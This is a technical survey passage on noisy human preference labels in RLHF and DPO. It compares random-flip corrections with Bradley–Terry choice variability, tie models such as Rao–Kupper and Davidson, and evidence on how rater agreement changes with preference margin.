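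In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) choose which pairs to show raters, with the explicit goal of predicting the better response in every pair. They assume that labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Given their goal, further labels must outvote any label that favours the worse response. At a margin of 0.5, a majority vote needs about 40 labels to pick the better response 95% of the time, and at a margin of 0.1 it needs more than 1,000. Zhao and Jun therefore direct questions to pairs whose order is still unclear, and they do not need to know the size of the margin once they are confident which response is better.

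The best experimental support comes from Gao and colleagues, who used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on labels from three simulated raters. One reversed the correct label at random, another followed the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature, and the third ranked responses by reward scores with random errors added. At the same rate of contrary labels, the three did similar harm, with no significant differences in win rate, which is how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's. Below a rate of 30%, another ten percentage points of contrary labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

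This is good evidence that contrary labels do similar harm whatever their source, at least as measured by win rate. But win rate depends only on which response has the higher reward, so it could miss distortions in the size of the margins. The experiment also used plain DPO, which has no flip rate, so it did not test the double count. The source of the noise did matter for the remedy. Gao and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with certain types of noise, and Liang and colleagues note that it was ineffective against random flips.

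### Whether the order is enough

If a developer needs only the order of the responses, the double count does little harm, but a flip correction also does little good. Liang and colleagues prove that DPO's fitted probabilities follow the flip formula, so flipped labels at any rate below one half pull those probabilities towards one half but never past it. With enough labels, the order therefore comes out right with or without the correction. With limited data, a correction could still affect the order by changing which labels influence training most.

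The same paper shows how easy it is to confuse the two aims. In the model that Liang and colleagues use for this proof, clean labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, but in a later footnote they assume that a clean label always has a probability above one half. That is true if "clean" means that the label favours the better response, but not if it means that no flip occurred, since a sincere label can favour the worse response.

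Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough when training depends on average reward. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action, worth zero, and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. People who always choose the better outcome prefer winning to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But on average the gamble is worse than the safe action if the win is worth 9, and better if it is worth 11. RLHF also maximises average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If one style of answer is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor, while another is reliably decent, the better choice depends on how large the differences in reward are.

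In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that counting correct orderings can also be misleading in practice. They trained language models with versions of DPO that use information about which of two preferences is stronger. The version that gave every preference equal representation predicted the preferred response about eight percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. It did better on close pairs but worse on clear ones. Another version, which was trained on strong preferences more often, was less accurate, but its predicted margins tracked the true ones better. The researchers recommend its sampling method when the quality of generated text matters more than accuracy. These results suggest that errors on clear pairs matter more than errors on close ones, a difference that a count of correct orderings ignores.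 They don't prove that a model needs exact probabilities, since a perfect ordering would be right on both close and clear pairs.

Using human randomness to recover the size of rewards is also open to objection, because the result depends on the assumed shape of that randomness. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge routes by total reward and always choose the better one, their choices may not reveal enough about the sizes to identify the best behaviour. The sizes have to be inferred from how often people choose the option with the lower reward. Suppose raters prefer one response 73.1% of the time in one pair and 98.2% in another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin in the second pair is 4 times that in the first. If the randomness follows a normal curve instead, it is 3.4 times.

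This is a good reason not to treat fitted margins as exact, but it does not justify counting close calls as flips. The inverse correction relies on the same assumed curve and also assumes a value for ε. In this example, changing the curve alters the ratio by about 15%, while wrongly assuming a flip rate of 0.25 more than triples a margin of 1. Developers who distrust the curve have reason to use only the order, or to collect direct judgements of preference strength.

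Zhu and colleagues' analysis suggests the same limit on correction. Their method gives less weight to parts of a response that seem likely to mislead training. For noise that depends on the margin, their condition for guaranteed improvement holds when labels are more random than the model's predictions. When the two are equally random, the noise and confidence terms "cancel exactly", and the condition no longer guarantees that a correction will help. This is the case for a Bradley–Terry model with the right margins, which already predicts that much disagreement.

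### When a flip correction is justified

A flip correction needs an estimate of ε that excludes disagreement on close calls. Developers could estimate it from pairs with a planted defect, like the reply that breaks off halfway. If they flip labels themselves, for example to protect raters' privacy, they also know the rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction under these favourable conditions. A language model wrote film reviews, and a sentiment-scoring program supplied the true rewards. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest calls, and then flipped labels with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels also reached 0.99. The correction therefore works well when the disagreement it removes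 comes from flipped labels.

Their test on human preferences is harder to interpret. They did not know the flip rate in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test data. With a seven-billion-parameter model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The best-performing flip rate is a training setting that doesn't measure how often raters slip. About 10% of the labels may have been slips, but accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, and robust DPO also pushes the rewards apart harder, which could help for other reasons.

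The flip rate ε is hard to estimate from ordinary labels. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), methods that estimate how often clean labels turn into noisy ones can be brittle in reward modelling because the rates are hard to identify. Even with the correct rate, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as plain DPO without flips, according to the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.10 and four times at ε = 0.25.

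Modestly overestimating the flip rate can be worse than not correcting for flips. With 5% slips and no correction, true margins of 2 and 4 shrink to 1.68 and 2.65. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 10%, the margin of 2 comes out as 2.56 and the margin of 4 has no finite solution. Without separate evidence about slips, the plain Bradley–Terry penalty is the safer choice.

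## Ties and forced choices between near-equal responses

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater has a preference to report, but a rater may have none when two responses are nearly equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The dataset marks the first reply as chosen, but ten reward models trained on the dataset scored it only 0.0027 higher on average.

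Liu and colleagues assume that raters who cannot separate the replies in a forced choice pick one at random, so each reply receives half of the tied judgements:

P(label favours A) = P(A judged better) + ½ P(tie)

When a rater reads two replies, finds them equal and picks one at random, the label carries no information about which reply has the higher reward. But it is not a slip, because the rater clicked the button they meant to click. Reversing the label would correct nothing, since the opposite label would be just as arbitrary.

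Coin tosses also differ from the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Those answers occur at the same rate at every margin, while coin tosses become rarer as the margin grows because there are fewer ties.

Forced choices between tied replies may not be random, however. Raters who see no difference in quality may favour the reply on the left, or the longer one. If they choose the longer reply in 60% of true ties, a Bradley–Terry model will fit a margin of 0.41 in favour of the longer reply. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post on research discussed below, warns that irrelevant features are especially likely to distort judgements between near-equal options.

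### What a tie can mean

A rater who declines to pick a winner may think the replies are equally good, equally bad, or impossible to compare, or may be unable to tell which is better. Interfaces group these cases differently. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators one option for equally good answers and another for "Both bad / cannot judge", which covers both annotators who thought the answers were bad and those who couldn't judge them.

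"Equally good" and "equally bad" both imply a margin of zero, so a Bradley–Terry model learns the same thing from each, that the two replies should get equal rewards, but not whether those rewards should be high or low. The difference matters when developers train the language model, because they want more replies like the good pair and fewer like the bad pair.

A rater may answer "cannot tell" because they lack the knowledge to judge, even when one reply is far better than the other. For example, if two replies recommend different doses of a medicine and the rater does not know which is safe, recording the replies as equal could teach the reward model something false. A developer would do better to drop the pair or show it to a pharmacist.

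To separate equality from incomparability, a developer could improve one reply slightly and ask again. A rater who found the blunt and warm replies exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, while a rater torn between comfort and bluntness may remain torn. The test is imperfect because a rater who overlooks small differences may also miss the improvement.

Some training methods infer ties without asking raters. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats every label as possibly correct, flipped or tied, and weighs these possibilities using the margin the language model currently predicts. It counts a pair as tied if the responses are similarly good or similarly bad, or if the margin provides too little evidence. The last condition describes the state of training, not the rater's judgement. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons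 with plain DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. This result also reflects how the method handles suspected flips, so it does not isolate the value of the tie category.

### Dropping the pair or splitting the vote

Many developers drop ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 used DPO only on pairs where one response was rated "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. Dropping pairs is sensible when annotators cannot tell which response is better or when the responses cannot be compared, but for true ties it discards evidence that the two rewards are close.

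Dropping ties can also make differences look larger than they are. If 20% of judgements are ties and one chatbot wins 60% of the rest, its share falls to 58% when each tie counts as half a win. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared both methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Including ties reduced the estimated margins between chatbots, especially the smallest margins, so the study describes estimates without ties as optimistic.

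Christiano and colleagues recorded half a vote for each side instead. The penalty for a tie is then the average of the penalties for the two possible labels:

½[−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)]

This penalty is lowest when the predicted margin is zero. Its slope is ½ tanh(Δ/2), so a tie has no effect on a pair that the model scores as equal and otherwise pulls the rewards together. Choosing the label by a fair coin toss has the same effect on average, but with more noise. At a predicted margin of zero, a forced label pushes the rewards apart with a strength of 0.5 in a random direction, while a half vote doesn't move them. These random pushes cancel out over many labels, but when a pair has only one label, they cancel only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike.

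### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

A developer can also add ties to the choice model itself. In 1967, Rao and Kupper supposed that judges cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, the rater perceives the margin with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. With θ = exp(α), the probabilities are

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−Δ))

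P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(Δ))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

The tie parameter θ is at least 1. When it equals 1, the threshold is zero, ties never occur and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a rule known as Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two responses to depend only on their strengths, exp(r). Adding a tie option should therefore leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The result is

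P(A preferred) = exp(Δ/2) / D

P(B preferred) = exp(−Δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D, where D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν.

The tie parameter ν is zero when ties never occur, and equal responses tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Chen and colleagues write 2ν in place of ν, so their values of ν are half those used here.

Setting θ = 1.5 and ν = 0.5 makes equal responses tie 20% of the time in both models. At a margin of 2 under Rao–Kupper, the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.135), or 0.83, and the worse one with probability 1/(1 + 1.5 × 7.39), or 0.08. The remaining 9% are ties. Under Davidson, D is 2.72 + 0.37 + 0.5, or 3.59, so the better response wins with probability 0.76, the worse one with probability 0.10, and 14% are ties. At large margins, each additional unit of margin divides the tie probability by about 2.7 under Rao–Kupper and about 1.6 under Davidson.

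The next table shows the margin that a plain Bradley–Terry model would fit, given many labels, if it dropped ties or counted each tie as half a vote for each response. Forced choices give the same margins as half votes if raters choose between tied responses with equal probability.

| True margin | Rao–Kupper: ties | Fitted, ties dropped | Fitted, half votes | Davidson: ties | Fitted, ties dropped | Fitted, half votes |
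|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.19 | 0.96 | 18.1% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 2.31 | 1.94 | 13.9% | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.39 | 3.92 | 6.2% | 4.00 | 2.99 |

The best simple way to handle ties depends on how raters produce them. If raters follow Davidson's model, dropping ties leaves the margins correct, while counting each tie as half a vote for each response shrinks them. If raters call a tie when the difference falls below a perceptual threshold, half votes are nearly right and dropping ties inflates the margins. Even where dropping ties causes no bias, it leaves fewer labels and removes any pair whose only label is a tie.

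Forced ties can also be mistaken for slips. At a margin of 4, a Bradley–Terry rater gives about 1.8% contrary labels. A rater who follows Davidson's model and tosses a coin on ties gives 4.8%, which an analyst who knew the margin would interpret as a flip rate of about 3%. The analyst could detect the mistake at larger margins, because ties fall below 1% at a margin of 8, while a constant flip rate would still be about 3%.

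Liu and colleagues derive how much the margin shrinks under Rao–Kupper and propose a correction for forced-choice data. The shrinkage never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.08 for θ = 1.5 and 0.51 for θ = 3. But forced-choice data don't show how many judgements were ties, so the developer has to assume θ. If the labels already follow the Bradley–Terry model, correcting with θ = 3 turns a true margin of 1.61 into 2. This also counts close calls twice, but less severely than assuming a flip rate does, because the correction adds at most 0.51 and always gives a finite margin.

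### Training with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models, setting both tie parameters so that equal responses would tie half the time. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter language model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, which they scored with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs. They also tested French–English translation and summaries of Reddit posts.

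Adding tied pairs to plain DPO, with the higher-scoring response recorded as the winner, made the output worse. With either tie model, the models trained on tied pairs performed about as well as those trained with plain DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

The researchers also tested whether the predicted margins could separate clear pairs from ties on new Chinese sentences. The table gives their results for β = 0.1, with each pair classified by the Rao–Kupper rule.

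| Training method | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model in the first row was trained only on clear pairs, without ties, and it predicted a near-certain winner for most pairs with almost equal scores. Training on ties greatly reduced this overconfidence, even with plain DPO. However, these ties came from an automatic measure, and human raters may call ties on different pairs.

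In the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues also report gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. For the mathematics experiment, Chen's conference slides define a tie as two randomly chosen solutions to a problem whose eight sampled solutions were all correct. Both solutions are correct, but one may explain its steps more clearly.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the Rao–Kupper formula with α = 0.5, under which two equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and treated responses with identical scores as tied. In one pair, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both score 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset marks one of them as preferred. Plain DPO always pushes the model towards the recorded winner,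 even when the model scores the responses as equal, whereas TODO makes no change in that case.

They also tested Mistral-7B on human votes from Chatbot Arena and compared TODO with DPO and two other preference-training methods, KTO and SimPO. The table shows how often each trained model identified the preferred response in pairs with a clear winner.

| Dataset and share of ties | TODO | DPO | SimPO | KTO |
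|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 77.20% | 76.40% | 77.80% | 73.80% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 76.40% | 75.00% | 76.35% | 74.27% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 76.80% | 77.47% | 76.27% | 74.80% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 78.47% | 76.33% | 76.33% | 74.80% |

With human votes, TODO gained from ties and achieved the best result. With UltraFeedback, every method except KTO did better without ties. The differences are small. TODO's lead over DPO with 20% ties is 21 pairs out of the 1,500 in the UltraFeedback test set.

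Results on MT Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score conversations out of ten, are also mixed. For Mistral-7B, TODO beat DPO at every share of ties, but TODO's score fell from 6.74 without ties to 6.24 with 30% ties. Its advantage without ties probably comes from the larger margin it requires on clear pairs, since there were no ties to learn from. For Llama 3-8B, TODO scored highest, at 6.91, with 20% ties. Guo and colleagues kept the dataset at 20,000 pairs, so each added tie replaced a clear preference. The comparison therefore does not show what happens when a developer keeps ties they would otherwise discard.

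Liu and colleagues found that a tie model consistently beat Bradley–Terry on a dataset with ties. Open-source language models labelled those ties, and the researchers call the lack of human-labelled ties their main limitation.

### Random labels on purpose

Training on ties can also make a model rely less on features that should not matter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study models that learn to rely on features that merely accompany good responses, such as length or flattery. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in these features, and label them at random or in both directions. A model that rewards length will predict a margin between two equally good responses of different lengths. Training on labels in both directions shrinks that margin, which requires the model to give length less weight.

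The 2026 post describes a test in which Llama-3.2-1B recommended hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, but in the training data irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with it. When the researchers reversed that correlation, a model trained only on clear preferences chose correctly 64% of the time. Adding 30% randomly labelled ties that differed greatly in the irrelevant details raised this to 87%. Ties that differed little in those details raised it to 77%, so the extra data alone does not explain the full gain. Accuracy on hotels like those in training hardly changed.

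Training on ties made plain DPO worse in Chen and colleagues' experiments but improved it in the hotel experiment. Chen and colleagues always labelled the response with the slightly higher score as preferred, while tie training deliberately balances the labels. They also measured quality on ordinary tasks, whereas the hotel experiment measured whether a model still chose well after a misleading correlation had reversed. Ordinary forced choices may not provide the same benefit, because raters who break ties in favour of longer replies would strengthen the correlation that tie training is meant to weaken.

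*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) recommends training on the ties to which the model currently assigns the largest margins, because a tie that the model already scores as equal gives it nothing to correct. Choosing ties this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

### "Slightly better"

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the half vote to graded answers. They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same" and 0.75 for "slightly better", and use the penalty

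−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ).

They assume that the average of Z over raters equals the share of the population who prefer the first response. For example, if 80% prefer it, raters might answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To make this assumption more likely to hold, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Raters would then be predicting other people's preferences rather than reporting their own.

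They generated labels from the scores of a large reward model and used them to train two smaller ones, based on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Adding "same" as a third label produced most of the gain in accuracy on RewardBench, a test set from outside the training data. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two labels to 85.8% with either three or five.

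They then varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs. RewardBench accuracy showed no consistent trend between 0% and 75% ties, but the predicted probabilities improved greatly. Raising the share from 0% to 25% cut the Llama model's average penalty against the large model's probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a penalty of 0.69, so the model trained without ties did worse than that. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

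Liu and colleagues argue that reward models do not need Rao–Kupper, since developers want rewards, not tie probabilities. The tie model also adds a parameter to tune, and more grades would require more parameters. The table of fitted margins supports their argument if raters have a small threshold, because half votes then barely change the margins. With θ = 3, however, half votes reduce a margin of 2 to 1.61, which makes modelling the ties more worthwhile.

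Their labels came from a formula that satisfies their assumption exactly, so the experiments do not show whether people use the grades this way. There is some evidence that people's grades are informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* audited HelpSteer3, a dataset with several graded preferences per pair, and found that stronger preferences from some annotators predicted greater agreement from another annotator whose answer was held back. The audit covered only pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed about which response was better, so it does not show how well the grades work on contested pairs.

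### Letting labellers stay silent

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) makes a stronger case for ties. It finds that standard preference datasets contain many pairs whose difference in quality is too small for the labeller to detect. Its method lets labellers declare a tie, sorts the ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad", and uses them in training. Labels that small language models gave this way produced better results than forced choices from larger models or human experts. The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's "resolution limit is more critical than increasing its capability".

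Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie option could make up for a weaker labeller. Suppose θ = 3 and the margin is 1. If the labeller has to choose and tosses a coin when the responses seem tied, 68% of labels favour the better response. If the labeller can declare ties, 42% of answers are ties and 81% of the rest favour the better response. To reach 81% with forced choices, a labeller would have to perceive the difference almost twice as sharply.

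The comparison between small labellers with a tie option and larger ones without it is good evidence for offering the option. But a larger labeller with the same option might do better still, so the comparison doesn't show that capability matters less in general. The method also combines several changes. One of them, sorting ties into good and bad pairs, adds information about absolute quality that a forced choice doesn't provide. Part of the improvement may come from that information rather than from letting labellers declare a tie when they can't tell which response is better.

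### Costs of a tie button

A tie button also gives raters an easy way to avoid a difficult comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, which the study interprets as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Low effort could explain this pattern, but so could conscientious annotators wanting a larger difference before naming a winner.

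Differences in raters' thresholds for calling a tie cause problems even when every rater is careful. Under Rao–Kupper, a rater with θ = 1.5 calls a tie 9% of the time at a reward margin of 2, while a rater with θ = 3 does so 25% of the time. A tie from the second rater is therefore weaker evidence that the rewards are close. The tie-aware versions of DPO described above use a single parameter for the whole dataset, so they treat both raters' ties alike.

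Some evidence also suggests that raters can perceive more than they report. For *SAM Audio* (2025), a system that isolates sounds in recordings, raters scored two outputs side by side and also chose which they preferred, as a tie-breaker. Combining the two tasks produced higher agreement between raters than scores or preferences alone, and the scores separated near-tied outputs more clearly. If raters had been choosing at random between those outputs, the extra question should not have made them agree more. They may have noticed a real but faint difference, or shared a bias towards some irrelevant feature. Choosing a winner may also have led them to exaggerate the difference in their scores. The combined task took about two minutes per item, twice as long as a preference alone.

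A developer could offer a tie option first, then ask raters who choose it which response they lean toward. The first answer records that the rater found the responses close. If different raters lean the same way more often than chance would predict, their second answers are not purely random, though the developer would still have to check whether the raters were responding to quality or to length.

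## Whether disagreement gathers on near-equal pairs

If choice variability causes most disagreement, raters should split about evenly when two responses are equal and agree more often as the margin grows. With a flip rate of 0.05, two raters agree on 50% of pairs at a margin of 0, 59% at 1, 73% at 2 and 88% at 4. Slips keep agreement from exceeding 90.5% at any margin. If slips caused most disagreement, agreement would be roughly the same on close pairs as on clear ones.

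A good test needs several labels on each pair and a measure of the margin that does not come from those labels. Few datasets have both, so researchers have used substitutes for the margin: how often one model beats another, how strongly raters say they prefer a response, how long raters take to choose, and reward model scores.

### Ties between closely matched models

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* measures closeness by win rate, the share of votes that one model wins over another when ties are left out. It covers 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 non-tie votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among those with a win rate within 0.10 of one half. The tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the win rate's distance from one half, so people declared fewer ties when the models were further apart. This estimate is imprecise because there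 are only 34 pairs. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.29 if the pairs are treated as independent.

Choice variability predicts a difference in this direction, but ties don't measure disagreement between people. Over 99.9% of the prompts received only one vote for a given pair of models, so the votes cannot show whether two people would agree about the same two responses. Even between the closely matched models, people picked a winner in nearly four votes out of five.

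The paper also counts near-ties in images and code. It calls a comparison a near-tie when the win rate is between 40% and 60%. If every pair of responses had the same margin, a 60% win rate would correspond to a margin of 0.41. The last column of the table shows how many votes a test at the 5% level with 90% power would need to establish that one side of a typical near-tie wins more often.

| Data | What is compared | Minimum votes | Near-ties | Votes needed |
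|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 34 pairs of models | 200 | 6 (17.6%) | about 506 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models | 10 | 710 (14.2%) | about 1,600 |
| BigCodeArena (code) | 66 pairs of models | 10 | 27 (41%) | about 1,364 |

The numbers of votes come from the formula 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. For the median distances reported for images and code, 0.045 and 0.049, the formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100 votes, somewhat fewer than the paper states but of the same order of magnitude.

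The shares are hard to compare because the image and code data include comparisons with as few as ten votes. A model that truly wins 70% of the time will win four, five or six votes out of ten about a third of the time, and so count as near-tied by chance. The 41% for code may therefore reflect the number of votes as much as the task. The chat figure is more reliable, because among models with at least 200 votes, those that looked near-tied after 50 votes still did so later.

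Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no link between how close two models' ratings were and how often votes between them were draws, using 106,000 Arena votes on 55 language models. When they grouped the votes by rating gap, the chance of a draw was about the same in every group except the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where it was only 4–11% lower.

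The two results may differ because the models in Tang and colleagues' 106,000 votes were more evenly matched. In the typical pair among the 34, the better model won 82% of the votes that had a winner. In Tang and colleagues' data, ratings predicted the winner only about 61% of the time. Over such a narrow range, the tie rate should hardly change. If equal responses tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 32% at a margin of 1, a relative fall of about 8%. The weak link is therefore consistent both with choice variability and with closeness having no effect.

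The questions people asked predicted draws better. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of them from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with the lowest difficulty rating and 35% more likely on those with the lowest subjectivity rating. If somebody asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will probably give the same answer, so the two responses are near-equal.

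Tang and colleagues also found that rating systems predicted later votes better when they ignored draws, even though the later votes included draws. The average relative gains were 0.5–3% across four systems. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help. A rating system normally moves two models' ratings closer together after a draw, but a draw on an easy question is evidence about the two answers and provides little evidence about the models.

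### What a win rate conceals

A win rate averages over prompts, so it can imply a margin that no actual pair of responses has. Suppose two models answer half of all prompts equally well, and the first model's answer is better by a margin of 4 on the other half. The first model wins 74% of votes, the same as if its margin were 1.05 on every prompt. Two raters would disagree on half of the equal pairs and about 4% of the clear ones, or 27% overall, compared with 38% if every pair had a margin of 1.05. A developer who treated all comparisons between these models as clear would mistake many close calls for errors.

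A 50% win rate also doesn't mean that the pairs are close. If each model is better by a margin of 4 on half of the prompts, the win rate is 50%, but raters almost always agree.

The win rate between the same two models seems to vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* estimates a typical between-prompt variance of 0.066 on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for which several people judged the answers. This is a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, though some of it may be noise from having few judges per question. The paper reports a higher variance for Chatbot Arena, 0.102, and attributes the difference to more varied prompts. That comparison is weak because Chatbot Arena has one vote per prompt, so real variation between prompts cannot be separated from the randomness of individual votes.

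### Agreement by stated strength

Raters' own judgments of how much better one response is apply to a single pair, so they avoid the averaging. The largest recent check uses HelpSteer3, a collection of more than 40,000 pairs from NVIDIA. Raters used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared a held-back rater with the other raters, keeping only cases where the others agreed. The held-back rater sided with them 96.35% of the time when the average strength of their ratings was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% of the time in the two stronger groups, which together contained 3,929 answers.

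The preparation of the data guarantees the 100% agreement on the clearer pairs, so this result doesn't show that raters never slip. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three closest to one another. If those three still spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. For example, if two of the labels are 2, a third label favoring the other response would be −1 or lower, at least three points away, and the pair would be dropped. Opposing labels can remain together only if they are −1 and 1.

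All the remaining disagreement is therefore between raters who answered "slightly better", whatever the original labels looked like. Wang and colleagues exclude even these splits from reward model training, because two labels of 1 and one of −1 average 1/3, which rounds to zero, and they do not train on pairs with an overall score of zero.

The filter makes a large difference. For the earlier version of the dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels, and Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for the filtered ones. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. For MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.268.

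Two older reports do not depend on this filter. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chatbots, shows how often reward models agreed with raters' labels at each strength of preference the raters stated. Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and one on safety, and tested each on labels left out of its training.

| Rater's answer | Helpfulness: reward model agrees | Safety: reward model agrees |
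|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |

The figures start close to chance and rise with every step, as choice variability predicts. They also set an upper limit on the share of the strongest labels that are contrary. A perfect reward model would disagree only with contrary labels, and as long as most labels favour the better response, a reward model's mistakes can only add to the disagreement. Sampling error aside, contrary labels therefore make up at most about 6% of the "significantly better" labels for safety and 19% of those for helpfulness.

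*Llama 2* says that human raters also agreed more on distinct responses, but doesn't report agreement by stated strength of preference. In a separate evaluation with three raters per comparison, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, another measure that corrects for chance. It was near the lower end when two models had similar win rates and near the upper end when one was clearly better.

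*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts, measured agreement between people. Two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest, where one summary came from a baseline model and the other from a person. Agreement of 80% corresponds to a margin of about 2 if nobody slips, or to a flip rate of about 11% if slips cause all the disagreement. The rise from 65% to 80% is evidence for choice variability, because a constant flip rate would have produced the same agreement in both groups.

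The OpenAI researchers also tried discarding labels that raters gave with low confidence. Those labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate when trained with them. This makes sense if the low-confidence labels come from close pairs, where each label gives only a little information about which summary is better but most are still correct.

### Whether agreement levels off

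None of these results shows where agreement stops rising. In *Llama 2*, agreement increases most between the top two grades, by 13 percentage points for helpfulness and 18 for safety, so it is still rising at the top of the scale. The 80% for summaries comes from pairs that were easy on average, but some of them were probably close.

Agreement between repeated answers from the same person is also well below 100%. The 73.9% agreement for "much better" answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from only 46 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval from about 60% to 84%. The 12 answers that changed were not necessarily reversals, because the study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the study excluded them from the data for its reward model.

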